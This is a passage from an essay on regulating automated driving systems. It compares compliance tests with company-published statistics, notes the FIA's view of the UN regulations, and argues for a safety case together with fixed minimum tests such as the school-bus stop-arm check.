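Sifakis prefers rules and compliance tests to the American practice of letting companies publish their own statistics. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomes the UN rules but regards them as the start of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). The stronger position is to require both a safety case and fixed tests, with the tests as a minimum. A car that drives past a school bus with its stop arm out should fail whatever its safety case says, and a regulator can repeat that test after every repair. Other faults are harder to anticipate with a standard test, such as when a car stops following a police officer's order once a lorry blocks its view. The company has to look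 for such faults itself and show an assessor how it looked.
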